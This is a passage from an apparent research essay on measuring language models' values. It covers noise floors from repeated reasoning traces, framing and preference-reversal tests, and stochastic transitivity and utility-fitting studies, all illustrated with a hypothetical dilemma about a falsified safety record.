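When a model reasons, each reasoning trace can serve as a session. The researcher saves one trace, samples the final answer after it many times, and repeats this with a newly generated one.

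Suppose that each trace in the invented case leaves the model with either a 95% or a 5% chance of keeping the confidence. If two in nine traces leave it with the 95% chance, the model keeps the confidence 25% of the time overall. Two answers sampled after the same trace disagree 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for two answers with separate traces. If every trace instead left the chance at 25%, both figures would be 37.5%.

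The strong leanings that Yuan and colleagues measured after reasoning fit the first pattern. In that case, sampling a thousand answers after one trace would give a very precise figure for that trace but almost no information about the model, so the sample size is the number of separate traces.

Two studies of reasoning outside moral dilemmas are relevant here. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) reports that generating a trace raised the variance of a response's log-probability by up to ten times, and that tokens in the trace were harder to predict than tokens in the answer. These results measure variation in text, but two very different traces can end in the same decision. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) describes restarting a model from successive points in a single trace on mathematics problems and collecting the answer from each. Doing the same with the falsified record would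 show how far into the trace the model could still have chosen differently. This requires the trace itself rather than a provider's summary.

### How many of Madur's flips could be chance

Madur asked each of the five models to give a verdict on every scenario and to choose the ethical framework behind it from six labels, such as "utilitarian" and "deontological". A model's most common verdict and its most common label could each change when reasoning was on.

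| Model | Temperature | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdict flips (95% interval) | Framework shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | default | 33 | 1% (0–3%) | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 532 | 1% (0–3%) | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | default | 84 | 6% (2–11%) | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 912 | 8% (3–14%) | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 2,639 | 9% (4–15%) | 15% |

Within a single condition, the three verdicts were not all the same on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Madur gives only this range for the ten combinations of model and condition, without a figure for each, but the range is enough to set a rough upper limit on chance flips.

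If a model picks one verdict with probability p, three answers fail to be unanimous with probability 3p(1 − p). If the model is evenly divided on a scenario, that probability is 75%, and the majorities from two sets of three answers differ 50% of the time, so chance flips are two-thirds as common as non-unanimous scenarios. If it gives one verdict 90% of the time, they are only about a fifth as common. Seven non-unanimous scenarios would therefore correspond to between one and five chance flips, depending on how evenly the model was divided.

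Claude and Gemini each flipped once, which is well within the range expected by chance. GPT-5.5's six flips could also be chance. If nine scenarios were evenly divided, about seven would be non-unanimous on average, and six or more would flip by chance about a quarter of the time. Eight or more would flip only about 2% of the time, so DeepSeek and Qwen probably flipped more often than chance explains, even on the assumption least favourable to them.

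The temperature settings weaken that conclusion. Madur ran DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature 0, where three reasoned runs may follow much the same trace. If the invented model's most probable trace ended in reporting, all three runs could report even if a third of the traces at temperature 1 ended the other way. So the noise floor for these two models probably leaves out most of the variation between traces, and some of their flips may come from comparing one direct answer with one line of reasoning.

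The models that flipped most also reasoned longest, but reasoning length doesn't fully explain which models flipped more. Gemini used about six times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.5 but flipped less.

Framework labels shifted more often than verdicts in every model, and Madur concludes that reasoning relabels the rationale more often than it changes the verdict. But labels also varied more than verdicts between runs of the same condition, differing on 4 to 22 scenarios. If each of those scenarios has two competing labels, 22 of them could produce about 15 shifts by chance. That is more shifts than three of the models showed and as many as Qwen showed. Comparing labels with verdicts therefore requires a separate estimate of chance variation for each.

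Chance can also make reasoning seem to increase agreement between models. On the 21 scenarios where the five models' direct verdicts were not all the same, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten after reasoning. Madur treats the rise as suggestive, because it would not be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Some scenarios will also have entered the disputed group through chance variation in the direct verdicts, and these would tend to show more agreement on any second measurement, with or without reasoning. The other 79 scenarios started with complete agreement, so agreement on them could only fall, as it did on four. A second batch of direct answers would show how much of both changes happens without reasoning.

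### Whether reasoning makes answers more repeatable

Reasoning could plausibly push repeatability either way, since it adds random draws but can end in a firmer decision.

*Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (Kour, Nakash et al., 2025) asked ten models survey questions on 20 topics, repeating each question five times at default settings. The models answered directly, after a prompt to reason, or after a further prompt to reconsider that reasoning. Answers ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, with refusals treated separately. The reliability score is 1 minus half the average distance between repeated answers, so a score of 0.92 means two answers to the same question differ by about a third of a step on average.

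Reasoning lowered the score in nine of the ten models, usually by 0.01 to 0.04, and raised it from 0.89 to 0.90 in DeepSeek 2.5. After reconsidering, nine models scored below their direct answers and DeepSeek 3 scored the same. LLaMA 3.2 3B dropped the most, from 0.92 to 0.82, more than doubling the average distance between its repeated answers.

Kour and colleagues found no consistent increase in invalid answers or refusals that could account for the decline. They suggest that reasoning reveals conflicting considerations, or that different lines of reasoning lead to different answers. The second explanation is variation between traces. The first is more interesting for value revision, since a model might reasonably become less certain when its reasoning identifies a real conflict, but the scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

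These models are now old, and their reasoning was prompted rather than built in. Newer evidence points the other way. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used graded ratings to estimate how strongly each model favoured one side of a dilemma, then measured how sharply its forced choices followed that leaning. Huang calls this measure decisiveness, and it corresponds to the noise t in the formula for the invented model. Across ten recent models, all at temperature 1, it ranged from 0.03, where choices switch abruptly from one side to the other, to 0.95, where they change gradually. In a separate check on an open-weight model, the value halved when the model deliberated. This is close to the case in which reasoning reduces the noise without changing the balance of considerations, though the result comes from only one model.

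At low effort in Huang's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 used none on 99.1%. For these models, comparing "off" with "low" therefore mostly compares two sets of answers given without reasoning. Researchers could use the flip rate between the two settings as a rough estimate of how often choices change by chance, after checking that the setting has no other effect.

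Even without long reasoning, the noise floor varies greatly between models and tasks. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters every value question ten times. The questions came from a 40-item questionnaire, in which the model rates on a six-point scale how much it resembles a described person, and a set of 1,613 everyday scenarios with two possible actions each. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once in the ten runs.

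| Model | Questionnaire | Choice of action in scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

These rates are not comparable with Madur's because a model has many chances to deviate at least once in ten runs. If deviation were equally likely in every scenario, Llama's 29.3% would mean that it gave its usual answer about 97% of the time, and that two answers to the same scenario would disagree only about 7% of the time.

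Chance variation depends on the question format as much as on the model. GLM4-9B never changed its choice of action with two options, but when Du and colleagues added four more, including a neutral answer and a refusal to take a stance, its flip rate rose to 57.6%. A noise floor measured on a two-option question therefore can't be used for a rating scale or free text. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't replace repeated runs, because correlations between stated confidence and consistency ranged from −0.36 to 0.30.

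### Stable biases and close calls

A model can give the same answer reliably without that answer expressing a value. Mistral-7B gave the same answer to every questionnaire item in all ten runs, but it kept only about 21% of its original answers after small changes to the prompts. Its answers depended on details of the prompt that had little to do with the question. Llama-3-8B tended to pick the second option across many scenarios, and a strong enough preference for one position would make a model perfectly consistent on any question that always lists its options in the same order.

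The same caution applies when an entire pattern of answers is stable. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave models cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged their own health, for example by smoking or drinking. The models mostly held that patient responsible but still preferred to allocate the kidney at random. Reasoning, if anything, made random allocation more common. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable commitment to fair procedure, and the models also judged that allocation by behaviour would be unfair, which supports this interpretation. But a habit of choosing the least committal option could produce equally stable allocations.

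A value also doesn't have to produce stable answers. Suppose the danger from the falsified record is moderate, so that the two considerations balance exactly and the invented model, with no habit either way, keeps the confidence in 50% of runs. Reasoning then doubles the weight the model gives to safety, with t still at 2. The log-odds fall from 0 to −1, and the model keeps the confidence in 27% of runs. If reasons caused this change, it is value revision in the narrow sense. Two reasoned answers still disagree 39% of the time, however, so a rule that counted only consistent answers as evidence of values would miss the revision.

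Real models also vary most when the considerations are closely balanced. In Huang's data, the model answered logically equivalent questions consistently on dilemmas where it leaned clearly to one side, and inconsistently where it was nearly indifferent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four models, scenarios whose verdicts varied more across identical runs were also more likely to change verdict when the researchers altered the scenario. The correlations were modest, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for a DeepSeek model, so repeated runs can help identify fragile verdicts but will miss some.

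The choice distribution should be stable. If a second batch of 400 reasoned runs again gives about 27%, the researcher has a reliable fact about the model, even though she can't predict its next answer with much confidence.

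## Consistency across wordings and question formats

A second batch of 400 runs can confirm a model's choice distribution for one prompt, but it can't show whether the result depends on the dilemma or on the phrase "keep your colleague's confidence". To find out, the researcher has to describe the same choice in other words, or ask for something other than a choice.

Decision theorists say that preferences satisfy *description invariance* if they stay the same when someone describes the same options differently. They satisfy *procedure invariance* if different ways of asking, such as having people choose between two options or put a price on each, give the same ranking. People's preferences often violate both requirements.

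### Framing and preference reversals in people

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of a framing effect. In it, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Most people choose the certain programme. When the descriptions count deaths instead, so that 400 people die for certain under the first programme, most people choose the gamble. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarizes human studies as showing that people prefer certainty when choosing between gains and are more willing to take risks when choosing between losses.

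The same paper tested Jev, an AI decision model, on an edited version of the task. Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, regardless of framing. But the probabilities it returned for the options varied strongly with the framing, so recording only its choices would have hidden the effect.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets, many people put a higher price on the bet they had turned down, which violates procedure invariance. In most of these preference reversals, people choose the safer bet, such as an 80% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $40, but price the riskier one higher. One explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when pricing bets and more on the chance of winning when choosing between them.

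### A test for the shift caused by reasoning

The researcher writes several wordings that give the same facts and the same options. For each wording she measures how often the model keeps the confidence, with reasoning and without it:

shift = share with reasoning − share under direct answering

The shift passes if it exceeds the noise floor and has the same sign under every equivalent wording. Its size can vary.

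In the original prompt for the plant case, the model chooses between keeping the colleague's confidence and reporting the record. In a new prompt, it chooses between leaving the false record in place and reporting it. Keeping the confidence and leaving the record in place are the same act. The table gives the original result and three possible results for the new wording.

| Wording | Direct | With reasoning | Shift (points) | Shift (log-odds) |
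|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the confidence" | 60% | 25% | −35 | −1.5 |
| "Leave the record", shift carries over | 40% | 13% | −27 | −1.5 |
| "Leave the record", no shift | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| "Leave the record", shift reverses | 25% | 60% | +35 | +1.5 |

The model fails description invariance with and without reasoning, since it keeps quiet less often when the prompt mentions a false record. But that wording lowers the log-odds of keeping quiet by about 0.8 in both cases, and reasoning lowers them by 1.5 under either wording. The shift caused by reasoning is therefore consistent across the two wordings.

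With reasoning, the model gives the same answer under both wordings, but reasoning changed its answer only when the prompt mentioned a confidence. The word "confidence" may have biased the direct answers toward silence, and reasoning may have removed that bias. The model has become more consistent, but nothing suggests that it gives safety more weight.

Reasoning shifts the model's choice in opposite directions under the two wordings. A researcher who used only one wording would report a large effect of reasoning. One who pooled the two would report no effect, because the model keeps quiet in 42.5% of the pooled runs both with and without reasoning.

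Finding that the reasoned answers agree across wordings is therefore different from, and weaker than, finding that reasoning shifts the answers consistently. If reasoning brings the answers to two wordings closer together, it must have moved them further for one wording than for the other, so at least part of its effect depends on wording.

A researcher can test only some of the equivalent wordings. If reasoning moved the answer in a random direction each time, five new wordings would all match the original direction about 3% of the time. That figure assumes five independent tests, and five prompts that all contain the word "confidence" hardly count as that. The researcher also has to leave out wordings that make the model refuse to choose, as some trolley problems do. With 100 runs for each percentage, the difference between two shifts has a standard error of about nine points, so she couldn't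 tell a 35-point fall from a 27-point one, though she could easily tell either from a rise.

Passing rules out wording as the cause of the shift, but not a comprehension effect or a mode effect.

### How far rewording moves a moral verdict

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One language model rewrote the posts. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information.

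Surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the noise floor. A shift that has been shown to survive only surface edits has therefore passed a very easy test. Changes in point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. These edits either retold the story in the third person about "the main person" or kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon. For about 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict survived every surface edit but flipped under a change in point of view.

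Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions while keeping the posts the same. Their standard prompt asks for a verdict and then an explanation. Another asks for the explanation first, and a third moves the standard instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. Verdicts under these structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. The sample gives equal weight to each kind of verdict, including the shared-blame verdicts that flip most easily, so agreement would probably be higher on a typical set of posts.

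Asking for the explanation first resembles answering with reasoning, because the model writes before it commits to a verdict. On 100 unaltered posts, it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%, even though it gives the model no reason to change its mind. The flip rates are too close to distinguish the two changes, but the directions differ. Explaining first produced more verdicts that blamed both parties or neither, while moving the instructions produced more that blamed one party alone. The study did not test the two changes together, so it does not show whether the shift toward blaming both parties or neither survives a change of format.

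Four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) had flip rates of about 17% to 23% on the same balanced sample. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that deliberation does not remove the dependence on format. But they mostly compared different models rather than the same models with reasoning on and off, so these rates can't show how reasoning affected any one model.

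They also studied 9,831 reasoning traces from the three models whose traces are visible. In 45.8% of traces they found *verification*, meaning that the model checked its conclusion against the facts, reconsidered its first leaning or tried another interpretation. Verification was associated with less stable verdicts. Scenarios that prompted it under all three formats had 37.9% agreement across formats, compared with 76.2% for scenarios that never prompted it.

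When one model verified on a scenario, the others did so on the same scenario 85.2% of the time. This suggests that hard scenarios lead to both verification and changing verdicts, so verification may not have caused the instability. Frequent reconsideration in a trace is therefore weak evidence of a reasoned change. It may only show that the dilemma is closely balanced, and verdicts on such dilemmas also change for no reason.

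In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) presented 14 dilemmas to 16 models as opposing proposals, such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store", and asked whether the model agreed with each. A coherent model's rates of agreement with the two should add up to about 100%. Four small open models appeared to endorse the action 24% of the time under the first wording and 77% under the second. They rejected each statement about three times out of four, and the scoring counts rejecting "should not" as endorsement, so the higher figure does not mean that they favored the action more.

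Reasoning seemed to make Grok-4.1's answers more consistent across wordings. Across four wordings, including two more complex ones, the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement was 47 points without reasoning and 20 points with it. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and this is only one pair of model versions. If the improvement is real, the effect of reasoning must have differed by at least 27 points between some wordings. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that Grok passes the test for a consistent shift, though it still could.

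The way a model reasons also affects its consistency. When models in Lee and colleagues' mirrored scenarios reasoned step by step before answering, they more often favoured the same outcome in both versions. When they answered, argued against their answer and then answered again, they answered "no" to both versions more often than they did without reasoning. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has leaned toward inaction may use its later reasoning to justify that answer. A researcher who asks a model to reconsider its choice may therefore measure something quite different from one who asks it to reason before choosing.

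### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A preregistered experiment from 2026 tested for preference reversals in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 25,920 calls, with each model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. In separate calls, the models chose which bet they preferred in each of 28 pairs and stated what price they would accept for each bet. No call included earlier answers, so a model couldn't adjust its price to match its choice.

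Let p be the share of runs in which the model chooses the safer bet, and let q be the share of comparisons in which it gives that bet the higher price, with ties counting as half. If the experimenter pairs choices and prices at random, they disagree with probability:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If the model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the disagreement rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%.

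In the main format, this rate fell from 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings to 30.7% at the highest, and it fell in all four models. On its own, 48.4% is hard to interpret, because two coin tosses disagree 50% of the time. The experiment therefore also reported a lower bound, the least disagreement possible given the two shares:

lower bound = |p − q|

In the example, the model chooses the safer bet in 80 runs out of 100 but prices it higher in only 35. However the experimenter pairs the choices with the prices, at least 45 choices of the safer bet will be paired with a run that does not price it higher. For two fair coins, the minimum number of mismatches is zero, because the experimenter could pair every head with a head.

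| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |
| Remainder | 14.2% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the remainder, which fell by 10.6 points while the lower bound fell by 7.1. The remainder shrinks as a model's answers to the same question become more uniform. So reasoning mainly made the models choose or price more predictably, and did less to make their choices agree with their prices.

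Even the smaller fall is uncertain. An estimated gap between two shares can't be negative, so sampling error tends to inflate it. With ten choices per pair of bets, a model that chose at random would typically pick a given bet at a rate about 12 points away from 50%. More predictable answers also reduce this error, which could account for some of the fall from 34.2% to 27.1%. The bound is still too large at both settings for sampling error to explain all of it. Like people, the models were also much more likely to choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher than the reverse.

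A large lower bound need not mean unstable preferences. The key assumption in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) is that choosing and pricing can be noisy to different degrees. Suppose someone always prefers the safer bet. She chooses it 95% of the time but, because pricing is harder, prices it higher only 60% of the time. This 35-point gap is about as large as the language models' lower bound, even though her preference never changed. The basic version of the paper's model requires only that these two percentages fall on the same side of 50% for each person.

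They applied this idea to 323 earlier experiments. The traditional test counts any difference between the two shares as an inconsistency, but even under their strictest assumptions, only 20% of the experiments differed significantly from what stable preferences allow. Noise did not explain everything, though, because when they had choices and prices from the same people and assumed normally distributed noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The direction varied, with choices more cautious than prices in roughly half of the groups.

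For a language model, a researcher can estimate both shares for each pair of bets and count how often the two shares fall on opposite sides of 50%, as 80% and 35% do. The researcher can't get that count from the average lower bound, because two shares on the same side can be up to 50 points apart.

A reasoning model that chooses one bet in most runs but prices the other higher in most runs may not have reversed a preference, because different traces can end in different preferences. Suppose 60% of traces end in a slight preference for the safer bet and 40% in a strong preference for the riskier one. The model always chooses the bet it prefers at the end of the trace, but its prices are noisy. It prices the safer bet higher after 55% of the first kind of trace and 5% of the second. Overall, it chooses the safer bet in 60% of runs and prices it higher in 35%, although the preference each trace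 ends in is the same for both tasks.

Asking for both the choice and the price after the same trace would remove this ambiguity. But the model could then make its second answer match its first, so the researcher would have to vary which question comes first.

### Ratings, decisions and long answers

The plant dilemma has no prices, but a researcher could ask the model to rate how wrong it would be to keep quiet and how wrong to report. If reasoning made the model give more weight to safety, both the ratings and the choices should shift toward reporting. If only the choices shifted, the cause might be how the model makes forced choices.

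Hosseini and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning depended on the question. Across seven model families, reasoning raised the models' ratings of how responsible a patient was for his disease and for going without a kidney, but had no clear effect on ratings of his responsibility for his behaviour. The evidence on disease is borderline (p = 0.047, one of three tests). When the models chose who should get the kidney, reasoning hardly changed most families' choices. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v4-Pro gave the kidney to the patient labelled A in 32.8% of cases without reasoning and 1.7% with it. Researchers who used only ratings would therefore describe the effect of reasoning differently from those who used only allocations.

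In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared short choices with long answers. In the short format, models picked one of two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with a list of the values that support each action. The researchers used TrueSkill, a system designed to rate players of team games, to estimate a score for each of 301 values from these choices. If a model keeps choosing actions that support honesty, honesty's score rises, much as a player's rating rises when her teams keep winning.

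In their long format, they asked each model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its most preferred values. Values that tended to appear earlier scored higher. Across five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Further training to follow instructions and human preferences improved the match modestly. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched rankings from 5.

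Weak correlations can come from noisy measurement as well as from different values. Suppose both formats measure the same ranking, but each is so noisy that two repetitions correlate at only 0.5. The short and long scores would then also correlate at only about 0.5. Nair and Wang repeated the long answers, and the OLMo model, whose repetitions agreed poorly, also showed a weak match between formats. Some of the mismatch is therefore probably due to noise.

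The study also used small models and long lists of arguments, which differ from reasoning traces that lead to a choice. It still gives reason not to infer a model's values from the order or length of its arguments. A trace about the falsified record might begin with the colleague's trust because the prompt mentions it first, even though the model gives more weight to the workers when it chooses.

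### When a different wording carries information

All these comparisons assume the wordings mean the same thing, but people usually choose their words for a reason. "Keep your colleague's confidence" suggests that the model accepted the confidence and owes him something. "Leave the false record in place" suggests that the record is the model's responsibility. A careful reader could infer different facts from the two prompts and reasonably answer differently, which would be a change of derived preference rather than instability.

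Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept part of this objection. They note that changing the point of view can alter who seems to have acted, how clear the intentions seem and how close the people seem. A first-person post is also one party's account of a quarrel, while a neutral third-person version may read as though someone had checked it. When they made the narrator insist that he had done nothing wrong, the models blamed him slightly more often. People might do the same, and they wouldn't obviously be mistaken.

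Sometimes the facts change between prompts. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and compared their answers with their choices in particular cases. In one case, a car that swerves to avoid five pedestrians kills one person, and in another it kills two. A model that chooses to swerve only in the first case could be applying the same values to different numbers of deaths. *Framing Matters* (2026) criticizes earlier work on language models for mixing framing with persuasion and changes of fact.

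The objection is weakest where the relation between the wordings is exact. Reversing the order of the options, for example, gives a model no new information about the colleague. Elkins and Chun similarly chose pairs of affirmative and negative statements because different answers to loose paraphrases may only reflect different legitimate readings. Someone who thinks an act is optional can still reject both "should" and "should not" without contradiction, but human coders found that view in only 1 of 198 responses, so it can't explain much of the inconsistency.

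The objection is also weaker against a test of shifts than against a test of answers, because "confidence" has the same implications with reasoning on or off. Those implications could explain why the model keeps quiet in 60% of direct runs under one wording and 40% under the other, but they would not by themselves explain why reasoning pushes the two answers in opposite directions.

This could happen if the model inferred only while reasoning that "confidence" implies a promise, and gave the promise some weight. Reasoning would then move it toward silence under that wording alone. The shift would fail the test for a good reason, but the researcher still couldn't call it a general change in how much weight the model gives safety, because it depends on a fact that only one prompt suggests.

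She can check for this by stating in both prompts whether the model promised to keep quiet and who is responsible for the record, then asking the model under each wording what it believes about the promise and the danger. If those beliefs match and the shifts still go in opposite directions, the beliefs don't explain the difference. If the beliefs differ, the model has answered two different dilemmas, and she needs a better pair of wordings.

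## Transitivity and fit with the model's other choices

The researcher can learn more by adding a third option to the plant dilemma than by rewording it with the same two. In the third option, the model urges the colleague to correct the record himself. If the model prefers keeping the confidence to urging him, and urging him to reporting, it should also prefer keeping the confidence to reporting, which would make its preferences transitive. If it instead prefers reporting to keeping the confidence, its preferences form a cycle, and no fixed weights for safety and confidence could produce all three preferences.

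### Three strengths of transitivity

For a model whose answers vary, the definition has to refer to shares of runs. Let p(A, B) be the share of runs in which the model chooses A over B, and suppose that p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 50%. Transitivity then comes in three strengths:

- *weak stochastic transitivity*: p(A, C) is at least 50%
- *moderate stochastic transitivity*: p(A, C) is at least the smaller of p(A, B) and p(B, C)
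- *strong stochastic transitivity*: p(A, C) is at least the larger of the two

If the model chooses A over B in 60% of runs and B over C in 80%, it has to choose A over C in at least 50% of runs to meet the weak condition, 60% to meet the moderate condition and 80% to meet the strong condition. The majority choices form a cycle only if the weak condition fails.

In a common model of choice, each option has one score, the chooser adds independent random noise to each score, and the option with the higher total wins. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that every model of this kind satisfies strong stochastic transitivity.

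### How many cycles to expect by chance

A model that chooses at random between each pair of three options can give eight patterns of answers. Two of the eight are cycles, so 25% of triples will be cyclic.

Now give the model a fixed ordering, A over B over C, and let it err on each pair independently with probability e. A cycle appears if it errs only on A and C, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if it errs on both of the other pairs and gets A and C right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together:

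share of cyclic triples = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If reasoning lowers a model's error rate from 20% to 5%, the share of cyclic triples falls from 16% to just under 5%, even though the model's ordering stays the same. Fewer cycles after reasoning are therefore not evidence that the model revised a value. Value revision also doesn't have to reduce cycles, since a model could reverse its whole ordering and keep making errors at the same rate.

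The formula assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. If choices depend on the options' scores, the model confuses A and C less often than neighbouring options, because their scores are further apart. If the error rate is 20% between neighbours and the log-odds add up, it is only about 6% between A and C, and 7.5% of triples are cyclic. Closely matched options produce more cycles than widely spaced ones, so a comparison of cycle rates with and without reasoning has to use the same triples.

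Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, compared their results with both kinds of baseline. They had eight models choose between pairs drawn from 200 films, with 20,000 choices per model. Coin tosses would have made 25.0% of triples cyclic. They also simulated choices from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two films' scores gives the log-odds of choosing one over the other. These simulated choices made 16.1% to 19.9% of triples cyclic. The language models' choices made 3.8% to 12.7% of triples cyclic, so they were more transitive than scores with random noise would suggest.

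Jee and Shaw ran the models at temperature 0, and three of the eight gave the same answer whenever a pair was repeated. Sampling noise can hardly explain the cycles in those three models' choices, and the true-and-error method wouldn't detect the cycles as errors either.

### The claim that models have coherent utilities

The best-known claim that language models have coherent values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and fell below 1% in the largest. In the simple error formula, that corresponds to an error rate of about 1%.

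Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

If the means of two outcomes differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time. If both variances fall to 0.25 and the means stay the same, it does so 92% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense."

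Less noise could explain some of the decline in cycles. The larger models in the study were also more decisive, and a more decisive model produces fewer cycles from any fixed ordering. But decisiveness alone wouldn't make a utility function fit, because a model that chose firmly but arbitrarily on every pair would still produce cycles in 25% of triples. The evidence for some kind of ordering is therefore fairly good, but it comes entirely from direct answers.

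### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi and colleagues objected that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices doesn't show that the values extend to new cases. They used the 100 seven-step ladders described earlier to check whether the values do. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, reaches ordinary happiness at the fourth step, and ends with happiness more intense than any the person has known. When the alternative was saving an alligator from death, one of the 30 fixed alternatives, GLM-4.5-Hybrid chose the happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

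When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But averaged over 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, only 59.5% of the curves for the fixed alternatives rose or stayed level at every step up the ladder.

A 40% failure rate on the ladder test is much less alarming than a 40% rate of cycles would be. Suppose a model chooses A+, an improved version of A, over A in 97% of runs, and A over the alligator in 70%. To pass the ladder test, it must then choose A+ over the alligator in at least 70% of runs, which is the moderate condition. If it did so in only 65%, it would fail the test, but its majority choices would not form a cycle. Each curve also has six chances to fail, so if dips were independent, a dip at about 8% of steps would be enough to lower the pass rate to 60%. Ajayi and colleagues' result is therefore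 compatible with the very low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found.

Six models took the test with reasoning both off and on. The table gives the share of curves without a dip and the share with a statistically detectable upward trend.

| Model | No dip, off | No dip, on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
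| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five models and lowered it in GLM-4.5-Hybrid. The large gains were all in the GPT-5.4 family. The amount of reasoning may also have differed a lot between models, since Ajayi and colleagues list an output limit of 150 or 200 tokens for GPT-5.4 with reasoning and 3,000 for the other three models.

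The upward trend became less common in all six models, including the five that passed more often. Flat curves probably explain this. A model that always chooses the alligator, however happy the person is, has a curve with no dip and no trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves, and with reasoning on it had both the highest pass rate and the lowest share of upward trends. So reasoning may have made some models settle firmly on one side of a comparison without making them respond more regularly to the improvements.

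The pass rate also depends on how finely a researcher measures the shares. GLM-4.5's base version, which was not trained to act as an assistant, passed only 10.1% of the time, even though its curves were among the closest to a steady trend. Ajayi and colleagues took its shares from token probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so even a tiny dip would count as a failure. The other models' shares came from only 20 answers per comparison, which makes ties far more likely.

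### Whether reasoning reveals an order that was already there

Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning gives a model access to an order of values it already has, rather than creating one. They argue that if reasoning created the order, it should help most on the topics with the lowest pass rates, but it helped least on those. For GPT-5.4, the pass rate rose with reasoning from 7% to 10% on religion and from 56% to 90% on life and species.

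The religion result comes from a single ladder compared with 30 alternatives, so the rise from 7% to 10% probably reflects one additional curve. The GPT-5.4 models show the opposite pattern, since Nano had the lowest pass rate without reasoning and gained the most. The premise is also doubtful, because a model that constructs its preferences as it goes might have the most difficulty on contested topics, where it can generate good reasons for both sides.

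They also argue against noise on the grounds that it would spread failures evenly across topics, whereas the pass rate without reasoning ranged from 38% on personal freedom to 68% on life and species. But noise mostly changes answers to choices where the considerations are closely balanced, as Huang's data showed, and some topics may contain more such choices.

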